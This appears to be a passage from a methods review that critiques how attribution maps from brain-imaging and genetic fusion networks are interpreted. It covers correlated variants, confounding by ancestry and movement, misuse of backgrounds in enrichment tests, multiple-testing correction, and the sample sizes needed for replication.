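Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose a stricter rule: an input should get a significant score only if it has a statistical association with the trait. This rule excludes B, but it can also exclude inputs that matter only in combination. In the example with two signals, x1 alone is as unrelated to the class as x3 is, because s2 is equally likely to be positive or negative. Such interactions are a main reason to use a neural network on genotypes. Testing each high-scoring input separately is still worthwhile, but an input that fails could be a suppressor or part of a real interaction.

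### Correlated variants and connections

Suppose two variants are always inherited together, so everyone has the same number of copies, x, of each. A model with the output w1x + w2x makes the same predictions for any weights with the same sum. If the total effect is 1, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all fit equally well. A gradient map shows whichever weights the model happens to have.

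When two neighbouring genes have identical values in the data, how the model splits weight between them depends on training rather than biology. Plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their final difference equals the difference between their random starting values. Adding a penalty on squared weights pushes them towards an equal split. Retraining from new starting values can therefore move credit from one gene to the other without changing any predictions.

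Most neighbouring variants are not perfect copies of each other, but in small samples they come close. Hu and colleagues removed near-duplicates using a threshold of 0.9. If that threshold applies to the squared correlation, as is usual, a remaining pair could have r² just below 0.9. When the rarer letter makes up 30% of copies at both variants in such a pair, only about 4% of people have different counts of it at the two. In a training set of 240, that is about ten people, and chance differences among them could decide which variant gets the higher score. The same applies to the five variants in APP and the five in CAMK2A on the high scorers' list if they are this closely correlated.

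Sharing credit can also hide a real effect. If ten correlated connections divide a total score of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and an unrelated connection with a score of 0.2 ranks above all of them. Connections often correlate because adjacent regions with similar signals have similar correlations with every other region, and because noise in one region's signal affects all its connections (263 in the atlas Hu and colleagues used). An apparent hub in a map may therefore come from noise in a single region.

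Activation patterns don't solve this problem. They give two variants that are always inherited together the same value, whatever weights the model assigns them. This makes them more stable than gradient maps, but it also makes every close neighbour of a causal variant look important. Shuffled decoys, as in Reynolds and Pan's height study, have the same weakness.

A better approach is to score correlated inputs as a group, as researchers do with knockoffs. In the example with two variants, the gradients add up to 1 for every split if researchers keep the signs. With absolute values, the weights (3, −2) would add up to 5. A group score can show that the model relies on a stretch of the genome, but it can't identify the variant responsible, which may not be among the inputs. Hu and colleagues gave their network only 750 variants, so a variant could score high because it is correlated with one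 they left out.

### Movement, scanner and age

A confounder affects both an input and the trait, or is at least linked to both. Suppose people with a disease move more in the scanner than healthy people. Connection B then predicts the diagnosis, and a network can use it as a shortcut. B scores high here, as it did when the network was subtracting movement. Wilming and colleagues point out that attribution methods do not distinguish confounders from suppressors.

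Hu and colleagues excluded people who moved a lot and used regression to remove signal changes related to six measures of head position, three for shifts and three for rotations. This regression removes only changes proportional to those measures, so some effects of movement probably remain. Movement had no significant relation to the reading score in this cohort, so it is unlikely to be a confounder. But suppressors cancel influences that affect connections and are unrelated to the trait, so some connections in the study's maps could be there because they help the model cancel the effects of movement.

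All the scans came from one machine, so the scanner is not a confounder in this cohort. Age could matter more, since the participants were between 8 and 21 and connectivity changes as children grow. *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the connection between the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala strengthens with age in healthy young people from another project. Hu and colleagues' preprint describes no adjustment for age, but the published scores run from 55 to 145, which suggests they were already standardised for age. If so, age is probably not a strong confounder, though the network could still use age-related connections as suppressors.

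### How ancestry can make a variant look important

A hypothetical study has 1,000 people, half from each of two ancestry groups. One letter of a variant makes up 80% of copies in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The average reading score is 105 in group 1 and 95 in group 2 because the groups' schools have different funding. The variant has no effect on reading, so within each group the average score is the same for every genotype.

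| Copies of the letter | People in group 1 | People in group 2 | Average score, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 320 | 95.6 |
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 320 | 20 | 104.4 |

In the combined sample, each copy appears to add 4.4 points. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15, the association easily passes the genome-wide threshold. Geneticists call this problem population stratification.

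One of Hu and colleagues' quality checks would happen to catch this extreme case, because it removes variants whose genotypes depart strongly from the proportions expected under random mating. Here 320 people have one copy, while random mating in a single population would give about 500. But the variant would pass if the letter made up 60% of copies in one group and 40% in the other, because 480 people would then have one copy.

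A network can combine many such variants. With 100 independent variants, each at a frequency of 60% in one group and 40% in the other, counting the copies would identify a person's group about 99.8% of the time. The network could then predict reading scores from ancestry, and its map would spread the attribution over 100 variants that have no effect on reading. The result would replicate in a new cohort with the same unequal schools.

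Hu and colleagues' preprint describes no adjustment for ancestry, and Orlichenko and colleagues failed to predict the score within ancestry groups. Together, these facts cast doubt on both halves of the map. They do not prove that the network relied on ancestry, because analysing each group separately also reduces the sample and makes real effects harder to detect.

### Remedies and their limits

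Geneticists usually adjust for ancestry by running principal component analysis on the genotypes and including the first few components, which mostly track ancestry, in the regression for each variant. In the example above, including a component that separated the two groups would reduce the variant's apparent effect to about zero.

Adding the components to a neural network as extra inputs is less reliable. The variants contain the same information about ancestry, so the network can still use them to infer it, and the prediction can be attributed to either set of correlated inputs. Removing the components' effects from the trait, the connections and the variants before training is safer, but a linear adjustment leaves non-linear effects behind. The leading components may also miss recent or local differences in ancestry, and they can't capture social differences between people with the same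 ancestry.

Researchers can also match each patient, or each low scorer, with someone of the same ancestry, age and sex who was scanned at the same site. Matching does not require effects to be linear, but it works only for characteristics that researchers have measured, and it discards everyone without a match. The loss could be severe for a sample as small as Hu and colleagues used.

Comparing siblings controls for ancestry more thoroughly. Full siblings have the same parents, and chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child inherits, so a difference in genotype between siblings can't come from a difference in ancestry. The pseudo-controls in CALM, the autism study by Wang and colleagues, use the same principle, although they have no brain scans. Family designs need many more participants to detect a small effect, because siblings differ less than unrelated people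 do. They also don't separate a variant from its close neighbours, which are usually inherited with it, and one sibling can still move more than the other in the scanner.

Some researchers build the adjustment into the network. In adversarial training, a second network tries to guess a covariate, such as the scanning site, from the first network's features, and the first network learns to make that guess fail. The network of Zhang and colleagues, called MedIDL, instead divides its features into three sets: one for the disease, one for covariates such as age, sex and site, and one for other individual differences. For age, training pushes the similarity between two people's covariate features towards

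S_ij = 1 − |a_i − a_j|

where a_i is person i's age rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This allows features to follow age along a curve, which a linear adjustment would not. The complete training objective is to minimise

L = L_sup + λ_1 L_cov + λ_2 L_rec

The first term is the error in diagnosis, the second is the mismatch in covariate similarities, and the third is the error in reconstructing the input from all three sets of features.

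None of these terms penalises the disease features for containing information about age or site. If most patients came from one hospital, the first term would reward the network for encoding the hospital in the disease features, even if the covariate features already contained it. Zhang and colleagues report better accuracy than other methods on seven datasets, but this doesn't show that the disease features are free of such information, because a shortcut raises accuracy whenever it also works in the test set. Their analysis of how the features relate to disease and covariates is more relevant evidence. MedIDL has no genetic input, so it hasn't been shown to handle ancestry. If every patient came from one hospital and every healthy volunteer from another, no method could separate disease from site using those data alone.

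### Causes and consequences

*An imaging and genetic-based deep learning network for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* reports that Grad-CAM identified "crucial structural brain changes and risk variants linked to disease progression". The claims about brain changes and risk variants need different evidence, because the disease can change a person's brain but not the genotype they inherited.

Reverse causation is a particular problem for connectivity. Illness, medication, poor sleep and years of inactivity can change how strongly activity in two brain regions correlates. Scanning people before they have symptoms helps, but Alzheimer's disease begins damaging the brain many years before memory fails, so even an early difference may be a consequence of the disease.

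The genetic half of a map can mislead because disease can affect who takes part in a study. Healthy people whose parents had Alzheimer's disease may be especially keen to volunteer, and they are more likely than others to carry E4. That would make E4 look less important than it is. A variant can also cause a disease indirectly. Variants in the gene CHRNA5 raise the risk of lung cancer at least partly by making people smoke more, so a map of lung cancer that highlighted them would not point to a process in the lung.

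Whether researchers can draw causal conclusions depends partly on what they controlled. According to *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015), models that predict brain activity from a stimulus allow unambiguous causal statements in stimulus-based experiments. The researchers choose when to show a picture, so brain activity can't cause it to appear. Fusion networks work in the other direction, predicting a diagnosis or test score that the researchers did not assign. The same paper extends the warning about linear weights to non-linear models of this kind, so using a more flexible network does not remove the difficulty.

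Changing an input until the network labels the patient healthy doesn't identify a treatment either. A drug that strengthened a weak hippocampal connection might produce that label. But if the connection was weak because neurons had died, the drug would have changed only a sign of the disease, and the patient's memory might not improve.

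## Agreement with earlier findings and gene-set enrichment

Researchers most often defend an attribution map by showing that its brain regions and genes appear in earlier publications on the same trait. This is weaker evidence if a wrong map would often match the literature too. Suppose a map has a 50% chance of being correct, meaning that its features are related to the disease. If a correct map would match the literature 95% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, a match raises that chance to only 54%. If a wrong map would match just 5% of the time, a match raises it to 95%.

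An enrichment test is meant to show how easily a match between genes and earlier findings could arise by chance, but researchers often have no such figure for brain regions. According to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, most earlier studies of Alzheimer's maps judged the match by eye.

### The enrichment test and its background set

Databases such as Gene Ontology and Reactome sort genes into sets that share a function. An enrichment test compares a list of n genes with one of these sets. Let N be the number of genes in the background set, K the number of those that belong to the functional set, and k the number on the list that belong to it. If the list were a random draw from the background, the chance of finding k or more members would be

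P(X ≥ k) = Σ_(i=k to min(K,n)) C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and the expected number of members is nK/N.

Hu and colleagues drew a list of 31 genes for high scorers from their network, gCAM-CCL. Nine of them belong to a set of 335 genes called "regulation of neurotransmitter levels". Against a background of 20,000 genes, roughly the number of protein-coding genes in the genome, the expected overlap is 31 × 335 / 20,000, or about 0.5 genes. The chance of nine or more is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. Hu and colleagues report a p-value of 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and suggest, from this and similar results, that high scorers have stronger signalling between neurons.

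They used the online tool ConsensusPathDB but do not state the background gene set. If the user supplies none, the tool uses every gene that belongs to at least one set, according to the documentation in *R/cpdbOverRepresentationAnalysis.R*. The published p-value is consistent with that default. The tool may not have recognised two of the 31 genes, which have only provisional names. With the other 29 genes and a background of 20,000, the formula gives p = 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.

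But gCAM-CCL could not have selected most of those 20,000 genes, because its 750 variants came from at most about 208 genes. These were the 100 most active in the brain and up to 108 more from the variants linked to gene activity in every brain tissue. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of these genes regulate neurotransmitters, so the last three rows of the table are hypothetical.

| Background | Members of the set | Expected on a list of 31 | Chance of nine or more |
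|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 genes | 335 | 0.5 | 0.0000000014 |
| Hypothetical pool of 200 | 20 | 3.1 | 0.0008 |
| Hypothetical pool of 200 | 30 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| Hypothetical pool of 200 | 40 | 6.2 | 0.13 |

If 40 of the 200 genes belonged to the set, finding nine of them on the list would be unremarkable. Even with 20, the result would probably not be significant after correction for the number of sets tested. The p-value would be about 0.0008, and the published figures imply a correction for about 153 sets, which would raise it to about 0.12. The tiny published p-value therefore mostly shows that the 200 genes, which were chosen for their activity in the brain before the network was trained, have functions in the brain.

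Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) note in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* that a whole-genome background can suit studies of genetic variation, where any gene could appear in the results. This is true of an ordinary GWAS, but not of a network restricted to 750 variants.

Mistakes with the background are very common. Wijesooriya and colleagues examined 197 analyses of this type published in 2019 and found that only eight described an appropriate background. They also reran the test on seven datasets of gene activity, using first the correct background and then the whole genome. On average, 44% of the sets that were significant with either background were significant with both. Some newer software makes these mistakes harder to make. The program in *paraORA* requires the user to supply a background and removes genes outside it from every functional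 set before testing.

### Counting the tests and choosing the story

The enrichment tool also corrected the p-values for too few pathways. Hu and colleagues' q-values fit the usual formula, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides by its rank. Working backwards from that formula gives 14 pathways for the low scorers' list and 31 for the high scorers' list, but Reactome alone contains well over a thousand. Every pathway in the published tables includes at least four of the listed genes, so the tool probably ignored pathways with fewer.

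In *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024) explain why this is an error. Checking a gene set for overlap counts as a test even if none is found, so leaving out the sets without overlap makes the correction too lenient. In their experiments, the error mattered most for lists of fewer than 500 genes, and the lists here have about 30. For example, "pathways in cancer" ranks sixth among the pathways for low scorers, with a p-value of 0.0024. Its q-value is 0.006 when corrected for 14 tests, but would be about 0.4 if corrected for 1,000.

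Hu and colleagues were also selective about which results to interpret. The strongest result for low scorers is a stage of protein production, with five genes, several of which encode parts of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. They suggested that low scorers may have problems with brain development, but based this on weaker results, such as four genes in a set for midbrain development. The high scorers' table includes insulin secretion and gastric acid secretion, both with q-values below 0.0001, but they did not propose that strong readers differ in digestion.

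This habit also occurs outside brain research. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* identified 40 studies that used a flawed enrichment method, which reliably produces many significant results. Several of the studies discussed only a few appealing results without mentioning that hundreds of others were equally enriched. Hu and colleagues did publish some of their less appealing results.

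Even with the right pool, the formula assumes that every gene is equally likely to make the list, but some genes contributed more variants than others. A better check would be to shuffle the reading scores, retrain the network, apply the same selection rule, and count the neurotransmitter genes. Repeating this a few hundred times would show how often nine turn up by chance.

### The right background, and what survived

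Dolci and colleagues used the correct background for their enrichment test. Their 565 variants map to 334 genes, and they compared the high-scoring genes in each patient group with those 334. The test therefore measures whether the attribution map gives higher scores to some biological processes than to others among the candidate genes.

In the Alzheimer's group, four processes survived a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests:

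- intracellular transport (corrected p = 0.023)
- regulation of the assembly of protein complexes (0.041)
- establishment of localisation in the cell (0.045)
- cell development (0.047)

These are general processes with no particular link to Alzheimer's disease, and the first is a subtype of the third. The evidence for them is also weak. Dolci and colleagues ran the analysis on patients, converters and people with stable impairment. If they corrected for multiple testing within each group separately, as seems likely, correcting across all three groups would triple these values and leave none below 0.05.

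The abstract mentions endocytosis (the way cells take in material from outside), amyloid-beta and cholesterol, none of which is among the four processes. Endocytosis appears in the Alzheimer's group but did not survive correction. The amyloid and cholesterol processes appear in the converters, for whom the paper's text reports no process that survived. They come from a chart that shows the top 15 processes in each group, whether or not they survived correction.

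The amyloid and cholesterol results could still be right, because a small pool makes specific processes very hard to confirm. Suppose a process has six genes among the 334, and a list of 80 genes includes all six. The probability of this happening by chance is about 0.00016, which would be strong evidence in a single test, but a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 processes raises it to 0.16. Only large gene sets can easily pass this correction, and they tend to describe general processes.

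Neighbouring genes complicate the comparison between groups. The ten genes that appeared most often in the processes for patients and converters include APOA2, which helps transport cholesterol. The five most frequent for stable people include FCER1G, an immune gene, and Dolci and colleagues describe that group's processes as mostly immune. But APOA2 and FCER1G are next to each other on chromosome 1, so variants in the same short stretch of DNA could count as evidence for cholesterol transport in one group and immune processes in another.

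### Alzheimer's genes in, Alzheimer's genes out

An enrichment test with the correct background accounts for the preselection of variants, but preselection still affects which genes appear in the ranked list. Dolci and colleagues took their variants from an Alzheimer's GWAS, so a random ranking would also have produced many well-known Alzheimer's genes.

They selected about 198 of the 565 variants, then kept only those with positive scores. If half were positive, about 99 remained, or 17.5% of the total. Under a random ranking, a gene with five of the 565 variants would have a 62% chance of having at least one kept, and a gene with ten would have an 85% chance. This explains how the network could produce a convincing list of Alzheimer's genes even though its genetic branch could not recognise the disease by itself.

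A fairer test would be whether attribution scores within the 565 variants rise with the strength of association in a GWAS that excluded the same participants, since a random ranking would not show this trend.

### How easily a brain region finds support

Preselection affects brain regions less, since most studies include the whole brain or the whole cortex, but the size of the literature is a problem. *MambaKAN* (Gao and Hu, 2026) trained a network on functional connectivity from 174 ADNI volunteers (48 healthy, 95 with mild impairment and 31 with Alzheimer's disease). Its introduction describes weak connectivity in the default-mode network as a sensitive biomarker of the disease. However, the top region in the gradient map for all four diagnostic groups, including the healthy one, was a small part of the vermis, the narrow strip down the middle of the cerebellum. This region scored two to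 three times as high as the second-ranked region.

Gao and Hu describe the cerebellum's high ranking as consistent with recent evidence that it plays a part in cognitive decline. For the regions ranked below it, they say the caudate's score in healthy people reflects intact cognitive control, the insula's in early impairment may show the brain compensating, and the amygdala's in Alzheimer's disease indicates widespread disruption. These explanations would work almost as well if the regions were swapped between groups. For example, a high caudate score in patients could have been explained as a loss of cognitive control.

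The cerebellum may well be involved in Alzheimer's disease, but this part of the vermis is a poor place to measure a functional signal. It is tiny, so its average comes from few voxels, and it lies beside a fluid-filled space that pulses with the heartbeat. The scans also came from three makes of scanner, which could differ in how well they capture this region. Comparing the region's connections directly between patients and healthy people, separately for each make, would be more informative than citing another study.

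Zhao and colleagues also found supporting publications for every region in their R-GenIMA map, which included the thalamus but not the hippocampus. If highlighting the hippocampus, the thalamus or the vermis counts as agreement with earlier findings, even a wrong map could easily meet that standard.

Some papers also treat disagreement with earlier findings as a success. Dolci and colleagues take the findings that match the literature as evidence that their analysis is trustworthy, and suggest that those that don't match may point to additional disease mechanisms. Either interpretation could be correct in a particular case, but if both are accepted, no result could count against the attribution map.

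### A comparison fixed in advance

A stronger approach is to choose the comparison before looking at the map and to quantify the match. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind NeuroPathX, did this for structural scans in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*. They combined 77 earlier studies, which covered 3,817 people and reported 773 locations, into one map of where Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. None of these studies used ADNI data. They trained networks on scans from 502 ADNI participants, and the best network separated patients from healthy people with 87% accuracy.

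They measured the match with the Dice overlap. For two sets of voxels A and B,

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both) / (voxels in A + voxels in B)

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.550, Guided Grad-CAM 0.540 and LRP 0.502. The weights of a linear support vector machine scored 0.479.

This comparison could have failed to find agreement, so it is much better evidence than a list of citations. The scores are still too favourable, because Wang and colleagues tried 17 levels of smoothing and 50 thresholds for each map and reported the best of the 850 results. Smoothing was reasonable, since the method for combining studies also blurs locations, but they chose the amount that gave the most overlap. Smoothing raised the overlap by up to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and by more than 0.3 for the support vector machine. The differences between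 methods are small by comparison. They could have chosen the settings using half of the 77 studies and measured the overlap with the other half.

Wang and colleagues do not report how well an unrelated map would score after the same search. Two random sets of voxels, each covering 5% of the brain, would have a Dice overlap of about 0.05, but that is too easy a standard. Brain maps are smooth and roughly symmetrical, so a map with one blob in the right place gets hundreds of neighbouring voxels right at once. A test that treats voxels as independent will therefore exaggerate the significance of the match.

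Spatial null models deal with this by generating random maps that are as smooth as the real one. For the cortex, researchers can project the map onto a sphere, rotate it by a random angle and measure the overlap again. Rotation does not work for deep structures such as the hippocampus, so researchers instead simulate maps in which the similarity between values falls with distance at the same rate as in the real map. If 1,000 random maps each went through the same search over 850 settings and only five reached 0.55, the p-value would be about 0.006.

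A second control would use maps from networks trained on shuffled diagnoses. Integrated Gradients maps can show anatomical outlines even when a network has learned nothing, and random smooth maps would not reproduce those outlines.

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, also evaluated activation patterns, the correction for linear models described in the previous section. The patterns from the support vector machine scored only 0.363, lower than its uncorrected weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that deep networks can learn more meaningful features than linear models. The low score could also be because the patterns show shrinkage all over the brain, as they should in a disease that affects much of it, while the combined map keeps only the places where many studies agree.

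The overlap is also a poor measure of how faithful a map is to its network. If a network relied only on the hippocampus, and the hippocampus made up a third of the combined map, a perfectly faithful map would have a Dice overlap of 0.5, about the same as the scores above. A map that spread its scores over every affected region would have a higher overlap, even though the network used only the hippocampus.

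### When a match is good evidence

A match with earlier findings is most convincing when the comparison was specific and could have failed. Munroe and colleagues describe a study in which a network used functional scans to tell whether people were looking at bodies, faces, places or tools. The researchers compared the LRP map for each category with a meta-analysis for the same keyword from NeuroSynth, a database that combines results from many brain-imaging studies. The maps generally matched for bodies and faces, but less well for places and tools. The weaker matches make the other two more believable, because they show that the comparison was strict enough for some maps to do poorly.

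For genes, the equivalent would be a network that ranked APOE first for Alzheimer's disease when its input variants came from the whole genome and were chosen without reference to any disease. A random ranking would almost never put APOE first.

A mismatch with earlier findings can also be informative. If a network detects Alzheimer's disease from structural scans but its attribution map does not highlight the hippocampus, researchers should check for an artefact before announcing a discovery. The network might be using another region legitimately, but the hippocampus's link to Alzheimer's is well enough established to justify the check.

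A match with known findings gives much less support to the new findings on the same list. In the tests by Siegel and colleagues, Grad-CAM's success with the caudate did not predict its results for the neighbouring putamen. Likewise, the sensorimotor connections in the map by Dolci and colleagues need their own evidence, because decades of research on the hippocampus do not support them.

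## Repetition, new cohorts and genetic association tests

The sensorimotor connections that Dolci and colleagues reported in Alzheimer's disease would be more believable if they scored high again in a second group of patients. Fusion studies seldom check this, and research on simpler models of connectivity suggests that a map based on a few hundred people would change a great deal from one group to another. Genetic findings are easier to check because researchers can test a variant in hundreds of thousands of people who never had a brain scan.

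### Two maps from two groups of people

Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, measured how well such maps repeat. They used linear models to predict cognitive scores, using data from 958 healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project, each scanned for about an hour. They randomly drew 400 unrelated people 100 times, each time splitting them into halves of 200, training a model on each half and comparing the weights the two models gave to the same connections.

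Their measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its simplest form, for two sets of weights,

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

where B reflects how much the weights differ from one connection to another, and W how much the two weights for the same connection differ. The ICC is 1 if the halves agree exactly and about 0 if they agree no better than chance.

The models predicted cognitive scores with modest accuracy (correlations of 0.2 to 0.4), but the ICC was below 0.3 for every type of model, so less than a third of the variation in the weights repeated in new people. Doubling the sample, using activation patterns or using fewer, larger brain regions raised the ICC only slightly, and it stayed below 0.4. Models that predicted sex had a higher ICC, about 0.5. Testing each connection separately gave slightly more repeatable results than the models did.

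Many papers instead report that a map was stable across the folds of a cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people, so their maps will look alike even if a new sample would give a different map. Tian and Zalesky confirmed that comparing maps across folds overstates reliability. *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* uses a related measure, the share of subsamples in which a brain feature is significant. This can reveal a feature that depends on a few unusual people, but the subsamples all come from one dataset.

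Larger samples help a lot. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, found average ICCs of 0.75 for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health with 2,600 people, using activation patterns. These figures are compatible with the low ones from small samples. Averaging k independent maps should raise the reliability to

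k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

If a map from 200 people has an ICC of 0.2, averaging 13 such maps, from 2,600 people in all, would give an ICC of about 0.76.

Chen and colleagues also found that maps were more reliable for traits that the models predicted better. The brain differences linked to Alzheimer's disease are far larger than those linked to test scores, so maps for the disease may be more reliable than maps for cognition. Tian and Zalesky caution that their results may not apply to diagnoses. However, both studies used simpler models than fusion networks, whose attribution scores also vary with the random start of training, as Reynolds and Pan's height study showed.

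Chen and colleagues show mathematically that feature importances must be reliable to be accurate, but that reliable ones can still be wrong. A confounder such as head movement can distort an attribution map in the same way in every cohort. Researchers can also make a map more stable without collecting any new information. In *Task-guided generative adversarial networks for synthesizing and augmenting structural connectivity matrices*, artificial connectivity data from one type of generator gave steadier weights than data from another, but the paper warns that steady weights do not prove that a connection matters.

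*Explainable Deep Learning of Resting-State Functional Connectomes Reveals Network Biomarkers* (Rahman, Orka and colleagues, 2026) used scans from 5,285 young people, a sample large enough for a fairly reliable map. The study trained networks that predicted three intelligence scores with correlations of 0.44 to 0.58, then applied Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and occlusion to them. Agreement among the three methods would show that a result doesn't depend on one formula, but all three describe the same trained model. Training separate networks on two halves of the sample and comparing their maps would be a better test of "network biomarkers".

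### How many people a brain study needs

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used data from about 50,000 people in three large projects. The median correlation between a brain measure and a trait was about 0.01, and only the strongest 1% of correlations were above 0.06. In small samples, a correlation that weak reaches significance only when chance exaggerates it, so published effects tend to be too large and often fail to replicate. Replication improved as samples grew into the thousands.

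For a correlation r, the sample needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly

N = (z + 0.84)² / r²

where z is the number of standard errors that the threshold requires. At the ordinary 5% level z is 1.96, so a correlation of 0.06 needs about 2,200 people. Testing all 34,716 connections in Hu and colleagues' atlas, with a correction for that many tests, raises this to about 8,900.

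Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining many brain measures can replicate with far fewer people. The two positions partly agree, since Marek and colleagues also found stronger effects with such models. But the reply concerns whether a model's predictions replicate, and a reliable map also requires its weights to replicate. The models that Tian and Zalesky trained on 200 people predicted cognition modestly well but still differed in which connections were important.

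Better study design can reduce the number of participants needed. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that effects are easier to detect when participants vary more on the characteristic of interest. Hu and colleagues benefited from this by comparing only participants with reading scores in the top and bottom fifths.

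### Correcting an overlap for chance

Studies often report lists rather than full maps, and two long lists from a small pool will share many entries by luck. If each list has k entries from a pool of N, the expected overlap is k²/N. A corrected score is

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (k − expected overlap)

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical lists. Suppose two Alzheimer's studies each list 250 of the same 1,378 connections and have 80 in common. That sounds like 32% agreement, but chance alone would give about 45, so the corrected score is only 0.17.

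This correction assumes that every entry is equally likely to appear on the list, which is rarely true of connections or variants. Researchers can estimate the expected overlap more realistically by training pairs of networks on shuffled diagnoses and comparing their lists. For genotypes, they should group variants in linkage disequilibrium into regions, or loci, and compare those.

### Testing a fixed list in new people

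Overlap between two maps is still indirect evidence about biology. A more direct approach is to treat the first map as a source of hypotheses and test them without a neural network. Suppose a fusion study nominates 53 variants. Before looking at any new data, the researchers write down the variants, the letter they count at each one, the expected direction of each effect and the analysis they will run. They then find a cohort with none of the original participants and fit, for each variant j,

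trait = b_0 + b_j × (copies of variant j) + age, sex and ancestry terms

With 53 tests at the 5% level, two or three variants with no real association would pass by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 53 gives a threshold of about 0.0009, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. A variant's effect should also be in the predicted direction, but this can't be checked from lists that rank variants by absolute score, because they don't include directions.

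The sample has to be large. Suppose a variant explains 0.02% of the variation in a trait, a realistic figure for a trait that thousands of variants affect. The threshold of 0.0009 corresponds to 3.31 standard errors, so 80% power requires

(3.31 + 0.84)² / 0.0002 ≈ 86,000 people

The table gives the same calculation for other effects and thresholds.

| Variation explained | One variant tested (0.05) | 53 variants tested (0.0009) | Whole genome tested (5 × 10⁻⁸) |
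|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 39,000 | 86,000 | 198,000 |
| 0.1% | 7,800 | 17,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,600 | 3,400 | 7,900 |

A good map could help choose which variants to test, even if nobody trusted its scores as evidence. Narrowing the search from the whole genome to 53 variants would more than halve the number of people needed for the association test. If the map were poor, the list would miss the variants that are truly associated.

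The new cohort doesn't need brain scans, because the test involves only the genotype and the trait. Researchers can often look up their variants in the published results of a GWAS. Hu and colleagues nominated 91 variants for reading ability, and could have spent an afternoon looking them up in GWAS of cognitive ability, which have included more than 250,000 people. A lookup would not work for the variants Dolci and colleagues studied, because those came from an Alzheimer's GWAS. Brain connections can't be looked up this way, and testing them requires a second set of scans, processed with the same atlas and adjusted for movement and scanner.

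If the available cohort is too small to test each variant, researchers can test the whole list at once by adding up how many copies each person carries of the alleles predicted to increase the trait. If all 53 variants were real, equally strong and unrelated to each other, the total would explain about 1% of the trait, and about 740 people would be enough for a single test at the 5% level. If only ten were real, the other 43 would add noise and the test would need about 21,000 people. A positive result wouldn't show which variants were responsible. If the variants came from a GWAS of the same disease, researchers would also need to compare the result with those for random lists from the same pool.

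Testing variants one at a time will miss those that matter only in combination. Researchers can check these by repeating the genotype-swapping test on the new cohort, with the original network's weights unchanged. A failed test means little without a power calculation. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce links between personality and connectivity, but does not conclude that no links exist, partly because reliable results may need thousands of people.

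### The lesson of candidate genes

Before GWAS became affordable, geneticists also worked from short lists of plausible genes. *A review of self-supervised imaging phenotypes for genome-wide association studies* (Patel, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes early imaging studies that linked brain structure and activity to APOE, BDNF and a variant near the serotonin transporter gene. Many of these studies had small samples and reported exaggerated effects, and later studies found some of the associations weaker, inconsistent or hard to replicate.

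For example, in a sample of 200 people, a test at the 5% level will detect a variant that explains 0.02% of the variation in a trait about 5.5% of the time, while a variant with no effect will pass 5% of the time. A significant result is therefore almost no evidence that the variant matters. The result is significant only if the variant appears to explain at least 1.9% of the variation, nearly 100 times the true figure.

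In 2019, Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that had each been studied at least ten times for a link to depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. Many of them had seemed biologically convincing, for example because they affect serotonin. A list of genes from an attribution map can seem convincing in the same way if the genes are active in the brain, so it should also be tested against other genes in large samples.

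### Letting the association test choose the gene

Some researchers avoid the problem by making the attribution map last. They use a network only to describe the scan, run a GWAS to find variants associated with that description, and then make a map to see where in the brain the difference lies. An error in the map can therefore give the wrong location but can't add a false gene to the list.

Patel, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised deep representation learning enables phenotype discovery for genetic association studies*, trained two autoencoders, networks that compress a scan into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the scan from them. They used structural scans from 6,130 UK Biobank participants, without diagnoses or genotypes. One autoencoder used T1 scans and the other T2-FLAIR scans, and each gave 128 numbers per person. They then treated each of the 256 numbers as a trait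 in a GWAS of 22,880 other people.

Because they ran 256 GWAS, they divided the usual significance threshold by 256, to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. They found 97 loci, represented by 126 lead variants, and tested those variants in another 11,000 to 12,000 people at a threshold of 0.05/126. Seventy-one variants passed, confirming 60 of the loci, whereas only about 0.05 would be expected to pass by chance. This evidence is far stronger than the evidence for any variant list from the fusion studies, although everyone in both groups was white British and from UK Biobank. It concerns brain structure rather than disease, and none of the 256 features had a significant genetic correlation with any of ten brain-related conditions after correction for multiple tests.

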